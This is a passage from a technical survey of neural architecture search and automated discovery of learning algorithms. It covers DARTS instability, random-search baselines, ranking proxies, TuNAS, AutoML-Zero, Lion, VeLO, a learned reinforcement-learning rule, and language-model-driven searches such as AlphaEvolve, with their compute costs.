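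Skip connections help the large network during the search because they let the training signal reach its early layers. *DARTS-* (2020) points out that a skip connection both steadies the training of the large network and is a candidate for the small one, so its high strength could come from either role. *Fair DARTS* (2019) adds that a skip and a convolution work well as a pair, with the convolution making a small correction to what the skip passes on. When DARTS chooses the final architecture, it keeps the skip and discards the convolution that made it useful.

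There is little sign of this during the search. Zela and colleagues ran DARTS on a space of 81 architectures, all of which they had trained beforehand. It came close to the best one, then moved away from it after about 40 passes through the data. The large network's validation error did not get worse, but it became more sensitive to small changes in α. Reading off an architecture is a large change, since it turns a proportion such as 67 percent into 0 or 100 percent, so it does more damage when the error is this sensitive.

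Zela and colleagues therefore tracked this sensitivity and stopped the search when it rose quickly. This shortened the search and reduced the error from 4.42 to 3.41 percent in the skip-connection space and from 6.95 to 4.17 percent in the noise space. Ordinary tuning seems not to be enough, since *DARTS+* (2019) reports that changing the learning rate, the data split or the regularization of skip connections only delayed the collapse.

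### The random-search test

Neither ENAS nor DARTS had been compared with a strong random-search baseline. For ENAS, Pham and colleagues compared their image-classifier cells with one random pair of cells, and for DARTS, Liu and colleagues trained 24 random candidates. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search the same kinds of compute-saving techniques as its competitors and a similar budget. They tested two versions of random search in the DARTS search space.

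The first used successive halving, a form of early stopping. At each stage, the best quarter of the candidates trained four times as long, from one pass through the data up to 300. It evaluated more than 700 candidates in nine GPU-days.

The second version used shared weights but had no controller and no adjustable strengths. It trained the large network by activating a random candidate for each batch, then scored 5,000 random candidates with those weights. After four such runs, Li and Talwalkar trained the four winners from scratch and kept the best. They also reran DARTS. The errors below are for CIFAR-10 with cutout. The compute figures include choosing between finalists but not the final training.

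| Search | Run by | GPU-days | Mean error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | Liu and colleagues | 5 | 2.76 |
| DARTS, rerun | Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78 |
| Random search with shared weights | Li and Talwalkar | 9.7 | 2.85 |
| Random search with early stopping | Li and Talwalkar | 9 | 3.03 |
| Random search, 24 candidates | Liu and colleagues | 4 | 3.29 |

Repeated training runs of a single architecture varied by about 0.1 points, so the 0.07-point gap between DARTS and random search with shared weights is weak evidence that either is better. The gap between the two random searches is larger, which suggests that weight sharing helped in this space and that the gradient-based search added little. On Penn Treebank, random search with shared weights did best, with a perplexity of 55.5, compared with 55.9 for the DARTS rerun and 56.4 for random search with early stopping.

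These results slightly overstate how well random search performs. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the shared-weight version, its error averaged 2.92 percent over six runs, and a second run on Penn Treebank gave a worse perplexity of 56.5. The 9.7 GPU-days also exclude the trials of several settings they ran before choosing one. They claim that early-stopped random search matches ENAS on CIFAR-10, but they compare its best training run, at 2.85 percent error, with the published 2.89 for ENAS. Its average was 3.03.

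Full training took four GPU-hours per candidate, early stopping an average of 19 minutes and weight sharing about 0.8 minutes. With weight sharing, scoring candidates no longer used the most compute. Six of the ten GPU-days in the DARTS rerun went to training the four finalists in full. Liu and colleagues had trained theirs for only 100 passes, but in the rerun the finalist that led after 100 passes was the worst of the four after 600.

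Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 architecture-search papers from leading conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Researchers studying language-model search have since had to repeat the same kind of baseline test.

### Training tricks and narrow search spaces

If random candidates do nearly as well as the winners of a search, the accuracy must come from something other than the search. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method, they used the same procedure to train eight architectures it had found and eight drawn at random from its search space. Their baseline was the average accuracy of the random architectures, which is easier to beat than the best of many, as random search would use, but several methods still did worse. On CIFAR-10,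 the largest gain over the average was 0.69 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, the ENAS architectures were 3.4 percent less accurate than random ones.

They then held the architectures fixed and varied the training. Adding Cutout, longer training, wider layers, automatically chosen image distortions and other changes raised accuracy by more than three percentage points. The best of eight random architectures, with all these additions, classified 98.15 percent of images correctly, a quarter of a percentage point below the record at the time. Researchers who introduce a new search method along with a better training procedure can therefore credit the search with gains that came from the training.

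The DARTS search space also leaves little room for improvement. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from it, which averaged 97.03 percent accuracy and ranged from 96.18 to 97.56. Using a deliberately poor set of operations lowered the accuracy distribution by only 0.18 points. Most of the accuracy comes from how the cells are stacked and how information flows between them, which people had already decided.

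In such a narrow space, even full training ranks candidates unreliably. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice with different random starting points, the two rankings had a τ of only 0.48. Changing the number of cells, as DARTS does between its search and its final network, gave a τ of 0.54. Some of the ranking error that other researchers blamed on shared weights may therefore come from noise in the full-training ranking. Such noise does not explain Yu and colleagues' result on recurrent cells, because they averaged ten full training runs per cell and still found no correlation between the full-training and shared-weight rankings.

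### Cheaper proxies, training-free scores and tables of results

A search can also keep separate weights for each candidate and use less compute per training run. In *EcoNAS*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured how well different reduced training settings preserve the ranking from full training, and found that some are much more reliable than others. With the more reliable settings, their evolutionary search took 8 GPU-days, compared with 3,150 for AmoebaNet. This roughly 400-fold reduction is not adjusted for differences between GPUs, but it shows that a search could take only a few GPU-days without weight sharing.

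Training-free scores rate networks without training them. One kind sends a batch of images through a network with random weights and measures how differently it responds to each image. Another adds up how strongly the error depends on each weight. White and colleagues found that a simple count of parameters does surprisingly well against such scores, which points to a weakness in how researchers test them. Larger networks are usually more accurate, so a score that mostly tracks size will appear to predict accuracy. It will be far less useful for choosing between networks of the same size, which is the usual task when a phone or a budget limits how large the network can be.

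Tables such as NAS-Bench-101 save compute for people who study search methods. Once someone has trained every network in a space, a search can look up each score instantly. Pourchot and colleagues could run random search 500 times with almost no compute, whereas most earlier papers had reported a single run. But NAS-Bench-101 covers only cells built from three operations, trained on CIFAR-10 with one procedure. Researchers can therefore use it to identify bad search methods, but not to find an architecture for a new task.

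Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers that train in hours, so it is of little use for judging large Transformers. *Rankitect* (2023), a search system for Meta's ranking models, used much more data to compare two proxies against full training on 28 billion examples. One proxy started each candidate from shared weights and trained it further, and the other trained each candidate from scratch but stopped early. Shared weights gave the better ranking only up to about 200 million examples. Beyond that, training from scratch ranked candidates better, and the Meta team chose to train from scratch on 3 billion examples, about a ninth of the full amount.

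| Scores compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights and full training, recurrent cells (Yu and colleagues) | −0.004 | 50% |
| Shared weights and full training, NAS-Bench-101 (Yu and colleagues) | 0.195 | 60% |
| Two full training runs, DARTS space (Yang and colleagues) | 0.48 | 74% |
| Early stopping and full training, Meta (*Rankitect*) | about 0.8 | 90% |

The rows come from different search spaces, and candidates are easier to rank in spaces where they differ more. Still, a company with ample compute and a reason to care about small gains decided that the proxy that used the least compute was not accurate enough.

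### Where weight sharing beats random search

The best defence of weight sharing comes from searches over larger spaces with a limit on running time. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, argued that most of the negative results came from small datasets and sometimes from heavily restricted spaces. The team, from Google and Waymo, searched for ImageNet classifiers that had to run within a set number of milliseconds, as networks in phones and self-driving cars must.

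Earlier searches of this kind had rewarded a candidate with accuracy *Q* and running time *T* by the formula

**reward = Q × (T / T₀)^β**

where T₀ is the target time and β is a negative number. If β is too close to zero, the search largely ignores the time limit. If it is too far below zero, the search settles for fast but inaccurate networks. Bender and colleagues typically needed seven searches to find a value that hit the target, which multiplied the cost by seven. Their own method, TuNAS, used a new reward that reached a chosen running time in one search.

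TuNAS also extended weight sharing. In the largest search space, a layer had 252 possible configurations, so separate weights for each would have been trained on very few batches. TuNAS instead stored one set of filters at the largest size and switched off part of it to imitate smaller sizes. It also froze the controller for the first quarter of the search, so that the shared weights were reasonably good before they began to guide the controller.

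For the baseline, Bender and colleagues drew random networks within one millisecond of the target and trained each one separately. Training 15 to 30 of them took about as much compute as one TuNAS search. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent. The last column shows an earlier network from each space, found or refined by other researchers.

| Search space | Candidates | TuNAS | Best of 20 random | Best of 250 random | Earlier network |
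|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | 10²¹ | 76.3 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | 10²⁸ | 76.4 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 76.2 |
| Based on MobileNetV3 | 10⁴³ | 76.6 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 76.5 |

Early stopping, which Li and Talwalkar might object that this random search lacked, would probably not have closed the gap. It would have let the search try more candidates on the same budget, but even 250 fully trained candidates, using roughly ten times the compute of a TuNAS search, fell 0.7 to 1.7 points short. The comparison does not show how much of TuNAS's advantage came from the controller and how much from the shared weights, because the random search had neither. TuNAS only matched the best earlier networks, though it did so automatically and in spaces where random search did badly.

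The original ProxylessNAS space fixed the number of filters in each layer at values close to those from MnasNet, an earlier search that had trained thousands of candidates from scratch. Good results in this space therefore depended partly on that earlier search, which used more compute. When Bender and colleagues enlarged the space so that the search had to choose the filter counts, the accuracy of the best of 20 random networks fell by a full point, while TuNAS's accuracy did not fall.

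## Searching for learning algorithms: AutoML-Zero, Lion and learned update rules

TuNAS beat random search in large search spaces, but people had designed every layer in those spaces and chosen the learning algorithm that trained the networks. Other researchers have searched for the learning algorithm itself. A better algorithm could speed up the training of almost any network, so reusing it could save more compute than even a very large search uses. But almost all randomly generated programs learn nothing, and an algorithm that does best on small tasks may have no advantage on large ones.

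### AutoML-Zero: learning algorithms from school mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for complete learning algorithms with as little human help as possible. Each candidate is a short program with three functions. Setup runs once and sets the variables' starting values. Predict reads an example, such as an image, and writes a prediction. Learn reads the correct answer and can change anything in the program's memory.

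To evaluate a candidate, the computer runs Setup, then alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples. It then runs Predict alone on validation examples and measures the error. The programs can use 65 operations on numbers, vectors and matrices, including addition, sines, matrix multiplication and random numbers. The researchers kept to mathematics that students typically learn by high school and left out derivatives, so a candidate needs its own method for working out how to change its weights.

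The search used regularized evolution, the method that produced AmoebaNet, and started from empty programs. Each mutation inserted or deleted an instruction, rewrote one of the three functions at random, or changed a single number or memory address.

### How rare good programs are

Random search does well in many architecture search spaces because good networks are common there. To measure how common good programs are, Real and colleagues generated random ones and counted those that beat a hand-written reference on simple tasks, such as predicting one number from eight others. They made this much easier than the full problem by fixing the number of instructions and allowing only the operations that known solutions need. Even so, only one random program in 10⁷ beat linear regression trained by gradient descent when the relationship was linear. On other simple tasks, good programs were as rare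 as one in 10¹².

With the same total number of evaluations, evolution succeeded five times as often as random search on linear regression, and its lead grew as the tasks became harder. When the relationship was nonlinear, random search found no successful programs. The comparison was slightly biased against evolution, because the researchers counted at most one success per run in case a run had produced several copies of the same program.

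A simplified example shows why evolution's lead over random search grows. Suppose a program needs four particular instructions, and a random guess has a 1 in 100 chance of getting each one right. Random search has to get all four right at once, which takes about 100⁴ = 10⁸ attempts. If each correct instruction improves the score, evolution can keep it and look for the next, which takes about 4 × 100 = 400 attempts. In practice, the score rarely improves so consistently with each correct instruction, which is presumably why the measured lead on linear regression was only fivefold.

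On the nonlinear tasks, small "teacher" networks with random weights generated the correct answers. When a search used only one teacher, evolution copied that teacher's weights into the program. With 100 teachers, copying no longer worked, and evolution produced a two-layer neural network that learned by backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients. The researchers had again limited the operations to those that such a network uses, which made the discovery much easier.

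### What 10¹³ programs bought

For their main experiment, Real and colleagues lifted most of these restrictions and searched for programs that could distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 images. Evaluations had to be extremely short, so they used three techniques to shorten them.

The proxy tasks were small. A random matrix reduced each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256, and each candidate trained on at most 8,000 images per task. The search also avoided scoring the same algorithm twice. Many mutations, such as writing to a variable the program never reads, don't affect its predictions. The search therefore ran each candidate for ten training and ten validation steps, turned the 20 predictions into a fingerprint, and reused the score of any earlier program with the same fingerprint. This made the search four times as fast. Stopping weak candidates early, using hurdles like those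 in the Evolved Transformer search, made it another five times as fast.

With these techniques, one ordinary processor core could get through 2,000 to 10,000 candidates a second. In Google's architecture searches, one candidate had taken at least two hours on a GPU or TPU. Each AutoML-Zero run used 10,000 processes, with one core each, for five days:

**10,000 cores × 432,000 seconds × 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second ≈ 0.9 × 10¹³ to 4.3 × 10¹³ programs**

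This is an upper bound, since some processes scored candidates on larger inputs or on ten tasks at a time, which takes longer. The count also includes duplicates and programs the search rejected early. A run took 50,000 core-days, or 1.2 million core-hours. At an assumed price of one cent per core-hour, a run would cost $12,000.

The researchers did 20 runs, which would cost $240,000 at that price. In 13 of them, the best program beat a two-layer neural network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. They then tuned the constants of the best program overall and tested it on full-size images. It classified 84.06 percent correctly, compared with 82.22 percent for the two-layer network and 77.65 percent for logistic regression, a simpler linear method. The comparison was fair because the two hand-designed methods received as much compute for tuning as the evolved program received for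 search and tuning combined. On three other image datasets, the evolved program beat the network by 0.4 to 3 percentage points.

A two-layer network is a very weak baseline, and the winning program had no practical use as an image classifier. The search space could not express convolution or batch normalization, which good image classifiers of the time relied on. The result is more interesting as evidence that evolution can rediscover techniques that took people years to develop. The winning program summed its weights during training, which has the same effect on its predictions as averaging them. Removing this step lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points. The program also multiplied pairs of inputs together (which added 1.5 points), scaled its gradients to a fixed length (1.2 points) and added noise to the images (0.2 points).

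The search also required human work not included in the compute budget. Some evolved programs calculated their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from the length of a vector that happened to have a suitable value on the small tasks. On full-size images the value was wrong, and accuracy could collapse. The researchers had to find such lines in the code and replace them with tunable constants.

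### Whether cheaper hardware would be enough

Real and colleagues also ran a simplified search at three scales, with and without four improvements: fingerprinting, hurdles, swapping programs between processes, and running part of the search on handwritten digits. They counted a run as successful if its best program beat a plain neural network.

| Processes | Core-days per run | Success rate, plain evolution | Success rate, all four improvements |
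|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 500 | 0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0% | 53% |

The improvements helped more than a tenfold increase in processes, since runs with 100 processes sometimes succeeded with them and runs with 1,000 never succeeded without them. With the improvements, dividing the core-days per run by the success rate gives about 5,000 core-days per success for 100 processes and 9,400 for 1,000. The success rates are too uncertain to tell which setup needs less compute per success. But a group with few machines could apparently have repeated small runs until one worked, without using more compute overall.

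The researchers tested several compute scales because, they wrote, "today's high-compute regime is likely to be tomorrow's low-compute regime", so ideas that stop helping as compute grows will not last. They also hoped that a better search space would reduce the compute AutoML-Zero needed, as better search spaces had for architecture search.

Cheaper hardware alone would help much less. If hardware became ten times cheaper, random search on the same budget could find programs only ten times rarer, and the simple tasks above already differed in difficulty by a factor of 100,000. Evolution is better at finding rare programs, but good programs are far rarer in the full search space than in the restricted one where the researchers measured how rare they are.

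### Lion: starting from a known optimizer

Three of the four AutoML-Zero researchers later worked on *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023). This project searched only for an optimizer, the part of a learning algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights, and left the network and the gradient calculation unchanged. Instead of starting from empty programs, as AutoML-Zero did, it started every program in the population as AdamW, the optimizer that most developers of large models already used.

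For each weight *w*, AdamW keeps a running average *m* of the gradient *g*, called momentum, and a running average *v* of its square. Leaving out some small corrections, it does the following at each step:

**m ← 0.9m + 0.1g**

**v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²**

**w ← w − η(m/√v + λw)**

Here η is the learning rate and λ sets the weight decay, which slowly shrinks the weights. Dividing by √v gives smaller steps to weights whose gradients are usually large.

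Candidates could combine 45 mathematical functions in any number of statements. Good programs were rare here too. The best of more than two million random programs was still much worse than AdamW on a small task. Evolution clearly beat both random search and a search that could change only AdamW's constants, even though each had four times as much compute. Many architecture searches had failed similar comparisons with random search.

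Each evaluation trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one TPU v2 chip. Before running a program, the search checked it for errors and looked for an earlier program that did the same calculation. By the end of a run, about 89 percent of programs were duplicates, so reusing earlier scores cut the compute roughly tenfold. Each run used 100 chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, of which it evaluated 20,000 to 30,000. Chen and colleagues ran the search five times, then started a second round from the best program found. They put the total at about 3,000 TPU v2 chip-days, the equivalent of ten runs.

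### Selection on larger and larger tasks

The models that Chen and colleagues wanted to train needed more than 10,000 times as much computation as the proxy tasks. To check whether programs that scored well on the proxy tasks would also work at larger scale, they tested the best programs from two search runs on a task about 500 times as large. In both runs, the score on the larger task eventually began to fall while the proxy score continued to rise. The decline began about 15 percent of the way through one search and about 90 percent of the way through the other. Across 50 runs, those in which it began later tended to produce better optimizers.

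They therefore tested promising programs in stages, first on a task ten times as large as the proxy. Programs that beat the baseline there moved on to a task 100 times as large. Most failed before the longer tests. The 3,000 chip-days cover the search but not this selection. If all 50 runs were full-sized, they would have taken about 15,000 chip-days, five times the reported budget.

The program that survived was still cluttered. The researchers removed statements that made no difference, including an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine, and noticed that dividing a number by its own absolute value just gives its sign. The program also updated its momentum in two odd steps, which, with rounded constants, were:

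**m = 0.1g + 0.9v, then v = −0.1g + 1.1m**

Substituting the first into the second gives v = 0.01g + 0.99v, an ordinary running average with a long memory. After this tidying, the rule, which they named Lion, was shorter than AdamW:

**u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)**

**w ← w − η(u + λw)**

**m ← 0.99m + 0.01g**

Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by the same amount at each step, and only the direction varies. Earlier optimizers also used the sign of the gradient, but the search added two different rates, one for updating the running average of past gradients and one for mixing in the latest gradient to set the direction. Lion therefore keeps gradients in its running average for about ten times as long as AdamW, while the latest gradient still counts for a tenth of the mix. When Chen and colleagues used the same rate for both, the accuracy of a small image model trained with Lion fell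 from 79.5 percent to 78.2, below the 78.9 percent reached with AdamW.

### What Lion gained, and where it gained nothing

Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per weight instead of two. One image model needed at least 16 TPU v4 chips to train with AdamW but fitted on eight with Lion. Training steps were also usually 2 to 15 percent faster with Lion.

Lion's effect on quality depended on the task. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of a mid-sized vision Transformer from 75.5 to 77.4 percent. With strong augmentation (heavy random distortion of the training images), the gain shrank to 0.65 points, and on an older convolutional network it was only 0.1. When Chen and colleagues trained on 300 million images before ImageNet, Lion reached the same accuracy as AdamW with as little as a fifth of the compute. An image generator trained with Lion needed 2.3 times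 fewer steps than with AdamW.

On small text collections, Lion trained language models to the same quality up to twice as fast. But on a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, models of up to 7.5 billion parameters predicted text no better with Lion than with Adafactor, a relative of AdamW that uses less memory. The Lion models scored slightly higher on a set of language tasks, though the researchers considered text prediction arguably the more reliable measure. They noticed that the training tasks without a gain all used very large, high-quality datasets, which developers also use to train the largest language models.

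Using Lion in a single large training run could still save as much compute as the search used. At the chip speeds Patterson and colleagues measured, the search's 3,000 TPU v2 days correspond to a little over 900 TPU v4 days. Some of the tasks Chen and colleagues had in mind took days on 512 TPU v4 chips. A four-day run of that size takes 2,048 chip-days, so if Lion halved the training time, it would save slightly more than the search used. Google has used Lion in its system for predicting clicks on search ads, but there is no public figure for the savings. Where Lion trains no faster than AdamW, using it saves only memory and a little time per step.

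Later comparisons are less favourable to Lion. In *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a language model with 1.1 billion parameters predicted text about 2.4 percent worse when trained with Lion than with AdamW. This is weak evidence against Lion, because the paper describes no separate tuning for each optimizer. Lion takes larger steps than AdamW, so it needs a lower learning rate, ten times lower in Chen and colleagues' examples.

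*Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, still describes AdamW as the dominant choice. According to benchmark studies it cites, the gains claimed for new optimizers, including both Lion and those designed by people, may shrink when researchers tune the competitors equally well or train larger models.

### VeLO: an optimizer that is itself a neural network

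Lion is three lines of arithmetic that a person can read and edit. Other researchers have used, instead of a formula, a neural network whose weights encode the update rule. Training such a network is called meta-training, because each test of the rule involves training another model with it.

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained *VeLO*, a learned optimizer, at a larger scale than any before it. For every weight matrix or vector in the model being trained, a recurrent network takes in summary information, including recent gradients, the current loss (the training error) and the fraction of training completed. It then generates the weights of a second network, with four units per hidden layer, which computes the change to each individual weight. The second network has to be tiny because it runs once per weight at every training step. If it were bigger, a simple optimizer could take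 more steps in the same time.

The researchers improved VeLO with evolution strategies, a way of estimating a gradient from repeated trials. If θ stands for VeLO's own weights and L(θ) for the final loss of a model trained with them, the estimate is

**∇L ≈ average of L(θ + σε) × ε / σ**

where ε is random noise and σ sets its size. Directions of change that tend to raise the final loss get a positive value, so VeLO moves the opposite way. Every value of L requires a complete training run. The method averages over thousands of such runs because a tiny change in the optimizer can send a single run somewhere very different.

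Meta-training covered many kinds of small tasks, including image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers. To save compute, Metz and colleagues chose quick tasks more often than slow ones and gradually increased the length of training. Meta-training still took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 accelerators, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. This is about 120,000 chip-days, 40 times the figure for Lion, although the two projects may have used different chips.

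VeLO needed no tuning on 83 small test tasks, and on every task it reached a given training loss in fewer steps than AdamW's predecessor, Adam, with the best of 15 learning rates. It was more than four times as fast on about half the tasks and more than 16 times as fast on 14 percent. It also usually beat a close relative of AdamW tuned with 1,000 trials per task.

Avoiding this tuning could in principle save enough compute to offset the meta-training. Each test task trains in under an hour on one accelerator, so replacing 15 tuning runs with one run of VeLO saves at most about 14 hours. Meta-training took about 2.9 million chip-hours, so offsetting it would take over 200,000 such projects. Far fewer large projects would be enough if VeLO worked as well on large models.

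*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It* (2023) independently tested these claims on a benchmark suite from the industry group MLCommons. VeLO still needed tuning, because users must specify the number of training steps in advance and the best value varies by problem. It was no faster than competing optimizers at reducing the training loss and did not reliably find better solutions. The paper questions whether the 4,000 TPU-months were worth it. Metz and colleagues released VeLO publicly, so anyone can use it without repeating the meta-training, but that is no benefit if ordinary optimizers do just as well.

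### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and learns from rewards. Its learning rule is harder to design than an optimizer because a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. Human-designed rules usually have the agent predict something useful, most often the total reward it can expect, and learn from its prediction errors.

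Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project page for their *Nature* paper, describe a search that also left open what the agent should predict. An agent outputs its policy π, which gives the probability of each action, along with two lists of numbers, *y* and *z*, that have no predefined meaning. A second network, the meta-network, reads a stretch of the agent's outputs and rewards and produces targets for all three. The agent then adjusts its own weights to reduce

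**D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + extra terms**

where D measures the distance between two outputs and the hats mark the targets. At first the meta-network is random, and so are the targets. To improve it, the researchers calculated how a change in the meta-network would alter an agent's weights over a series of updates, and how those weights would alter its rewards. They averaged this over many agents playing different games. As with DARTS, gradients thus took the place of trying separate candidates.

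According to a detailed summary of the paper, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the search that discovered the rule Disco57 ran 128 agents on 57 Atari games, using 1,024 TPU v3 cores for 64 hours. The search that discovered Disco103 ran 206 agents on a wider set of environments, using 2,048 cores for 60 hours. A TPU v3 chip has two cores, so the searches took about 1,370 and 2,560 chip-days.

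| Search | Processors | Processor-days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero, one run | 10,000 CPU cores | 50,000 | A readable program |
| Lion | 100 TPU v2 chips per run | about 3,000 | A three-line formula |
| VeLO | 1,000 to 4,000 TPU-based accelerators | about 120,000 | A neural network |
| Disco57 | 512 TPU v3 chips | about 1,370 | A neural network |
| Disco103 | 1,024 TPU v3 chips | about 2,560 | A neural network |

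On Atari, Disco57 beat all previously published human-designed rules. It also worked in environments not used to discover it, which suggests that the Atari result doesn't only reflect a close fit to those games. It beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of randomly generated games, and would have placed third in a 2021 competition on the complex dungeon game NetHack. Disco103, whose discovery run used less than twice as much compute as Disco57's, did about as well on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the paper's main comparison.

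The environments used for discovery seem to matter a great deal. Oh and other researchers had earlier meta-trained a rule only on toy environments (*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). It transferred to Atari well enough to learn something, which was surprising at the time, but not well enough to compete with the best human designs. Disco57 and Disco103 were meta-trained on much more demanding games. This proxy task took more compute and produced a much better rule, although the method had also changed.

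Discovery was efficient by the standards of this field. The best Atari rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, as much experience as three ordinary experiments. A person inventing a rule would probably need many more experiments than that. However, each step of discovery takes more computation, because the gradients must pass through the agents' learning. Oh and colleagues released the weights of Disco103 under an open licence, so other laboratories can use the rule without repeating the search.

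Nobody has published an estimate of how much compute later users saved, so it is too early to say whether reusing the rule has saved more than the search used. Most of the evidence comes from games with a fixed set of actions, and according to the same notes, nobody has yet shown that the rule works in robotics or other tasks with continuous movement. A rule that works only in games would have few users outside research. People also designed the agent's architecture and the general form of the update.

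### Language models that propose optimizers

The evolutionary searches behind AutoML-Zero and Lion changed programs at random, and most of the changes were useless or had no effect. OPTScientist, a 2026 system from Li, Feng and colleagues, has a language model propose the changes instead. The model plays four roles: suggesting an idea, writing several optimizers based on it, testing them, and reviewing the results to decide what to try next. The optimizers are short programs in a special-purpose language, and a compiler rejects invalid ones before they use any training time.

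As with Lion, candidates advance to progressively larger tests. The search trains language models with about 50, 96, 201 and 514 million parameters, and gives the most weight to results at the largest size. Li and colleagues then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model with each of 16 optimizers. This model was only about twice the size of the largest one in the search, a much smaller increase than in Lion's case.

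The winning optimizer, RS-MR, modifies Muon, a human-designed optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. RS-MR evens out the rows of the matrix before Muon's main step, and makes smaller changes to parts of the matrix where the latest gradient conflicts with earlier ones. It scored 0.7984 bits per byte of text (lower is better), compared with 0.8029 for Muon and 0.8984 for AdamW. Most of the improvement over AdamW came from Muon's human design, which lowered the score by nearly 11 percent. RS-MR's changes lowered it by a further 0.57 percent.

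RS-MR led Muon at every checkpoint from step 250 to step 3,000, and ten optimizers from the search all beat Muon, so the gain is probably not just a lucky final measurement. But the comparison has no error bars, and more careful tuning of Muon might close such a small gap. RS-MR trains only the weight matrices inside the Transformer, and AdamW trains everything else. It is also unclear how much the four roles contributed, because the paper's appendix labels all ten optimizers as discoveries of OpenEvolve, a separate program-search tool.

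The paper gives no search budget, but we can estimate a rough minimum from the final comparison alone. Each of its 16 runs processed 3.15 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, excluding token embeddings, a run takes about 10¹⁹ operations. All 16 take about 1.6 × 10²⁰, around 40 percent of what Google's entire 2017 evolutionary search for image classifiers used. Without the number of candidates, the training compute and the language-model fees, nobody can tell whether spending the same money on tuning Muon would have produced as much improvement.

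## Language models that rewrite programs: AlphaEvolve and its cheaper successors

OPTScientist belongs to a line of systems that use a language model to change programs, instead of changing them at random. The first, Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023), found new mathematical constructions by using a small language model to rewrite short Python functions. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), edits whole programs and has made Google's data centres and AI training slightly more efficient. Google has not published what those searches cost, but open-source successors run similar ones for about $5 to $30. Prices are this low only when scoring a candidate takes little compute. As with architecture search, researchers later found that much simpler methods often did about as well on the same budget.

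### The AlphaEvolve loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a search that starts from a working program, however crude. The user marks the parts that may change and writes a function that runs any version of the program and returns its score. The search then repeats five steps:

1. Pick one program from the archive as the parent, plus a few other good ones as inspiration.
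2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background material, such as research papers.
3. Have a language model write edits, each giving a passage of the parent's code and its replacement.
4. Apply the edits, run the new program and score it.
5. Add the program and its score to the archive.

The archive keeps good programs of different kinds so that the search continues to explore other ideas after an early success. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly suggests many programs, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, a stronger language model, occasionally adds better ones. AlphaEvolve runs small tests on each new program first and harder tests only if it passes, like the hurdles in the Evolved Transformer search.

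In many of the mathematical problems, each candidate is a procedure that searches for an answer. It gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. At 1,000 seconds each, a thousand candidates would take about 12 processor-days if each used one processor, plus the language model's time.

### Why informed edits need fewer candidates

AutoML-Zero and Lion searched by random mutation. One AutoML-Zero run tried as many as 4 × 10¹³ programs, and one Lion run tried 200,000 to 300,000. FunSearch used millions of samples from its language model, and AlphaEvolve needed only thousands.

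Most of the random changes in those two searches were wasted. A language model is trained on a great deal of human code, so its edits usually run and often use techniques already known to work. It can also make several changes that depend on each other. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the model edits a program that trains a small image classifier. In a single edit, it doubles the number of blocks in the network, replaces the Adam optimizer with AdamW, and explains why each change should help.

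In the earlier example, guessing all four required instructions at once took about 10⁸ random attempts. If a language model gets each instruction right one time in three, it takes 3⁴ = 81 attempts. Evolution also lets the search build on partial successes. AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. It came from a program that had gone through 15 successive edits.

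The drop from FunSearch's millions of samples to AlphaEvolve's thousands overstates how much money is saved. FunSearch used small models, so its samples were cheap, and it changed only 10 to 20 lines of code at a time. AlphaEvolve uses larger models and longer prompts, and its programs run to hundreds of lines, so each sample costs more. The sample count also leaves out the compute used to train the language model, although millions of other users share that cost.

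### What AlphaEvolve saved Google, and what it used

AlphaEvolve's largest reported saving comes from a short formula that helps assign waiting jobs to machines in a data centre. The formula recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. This capacity would otherwise sit idle, for example because a machine had run out of memory but still had free processors.

AlphaEvolve made a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, in this case matrix multiplication. The two figures imply that this kernel had taken up only about 5 percent of training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for Transformers, by 32 percent in one model that Google runs at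 scale.

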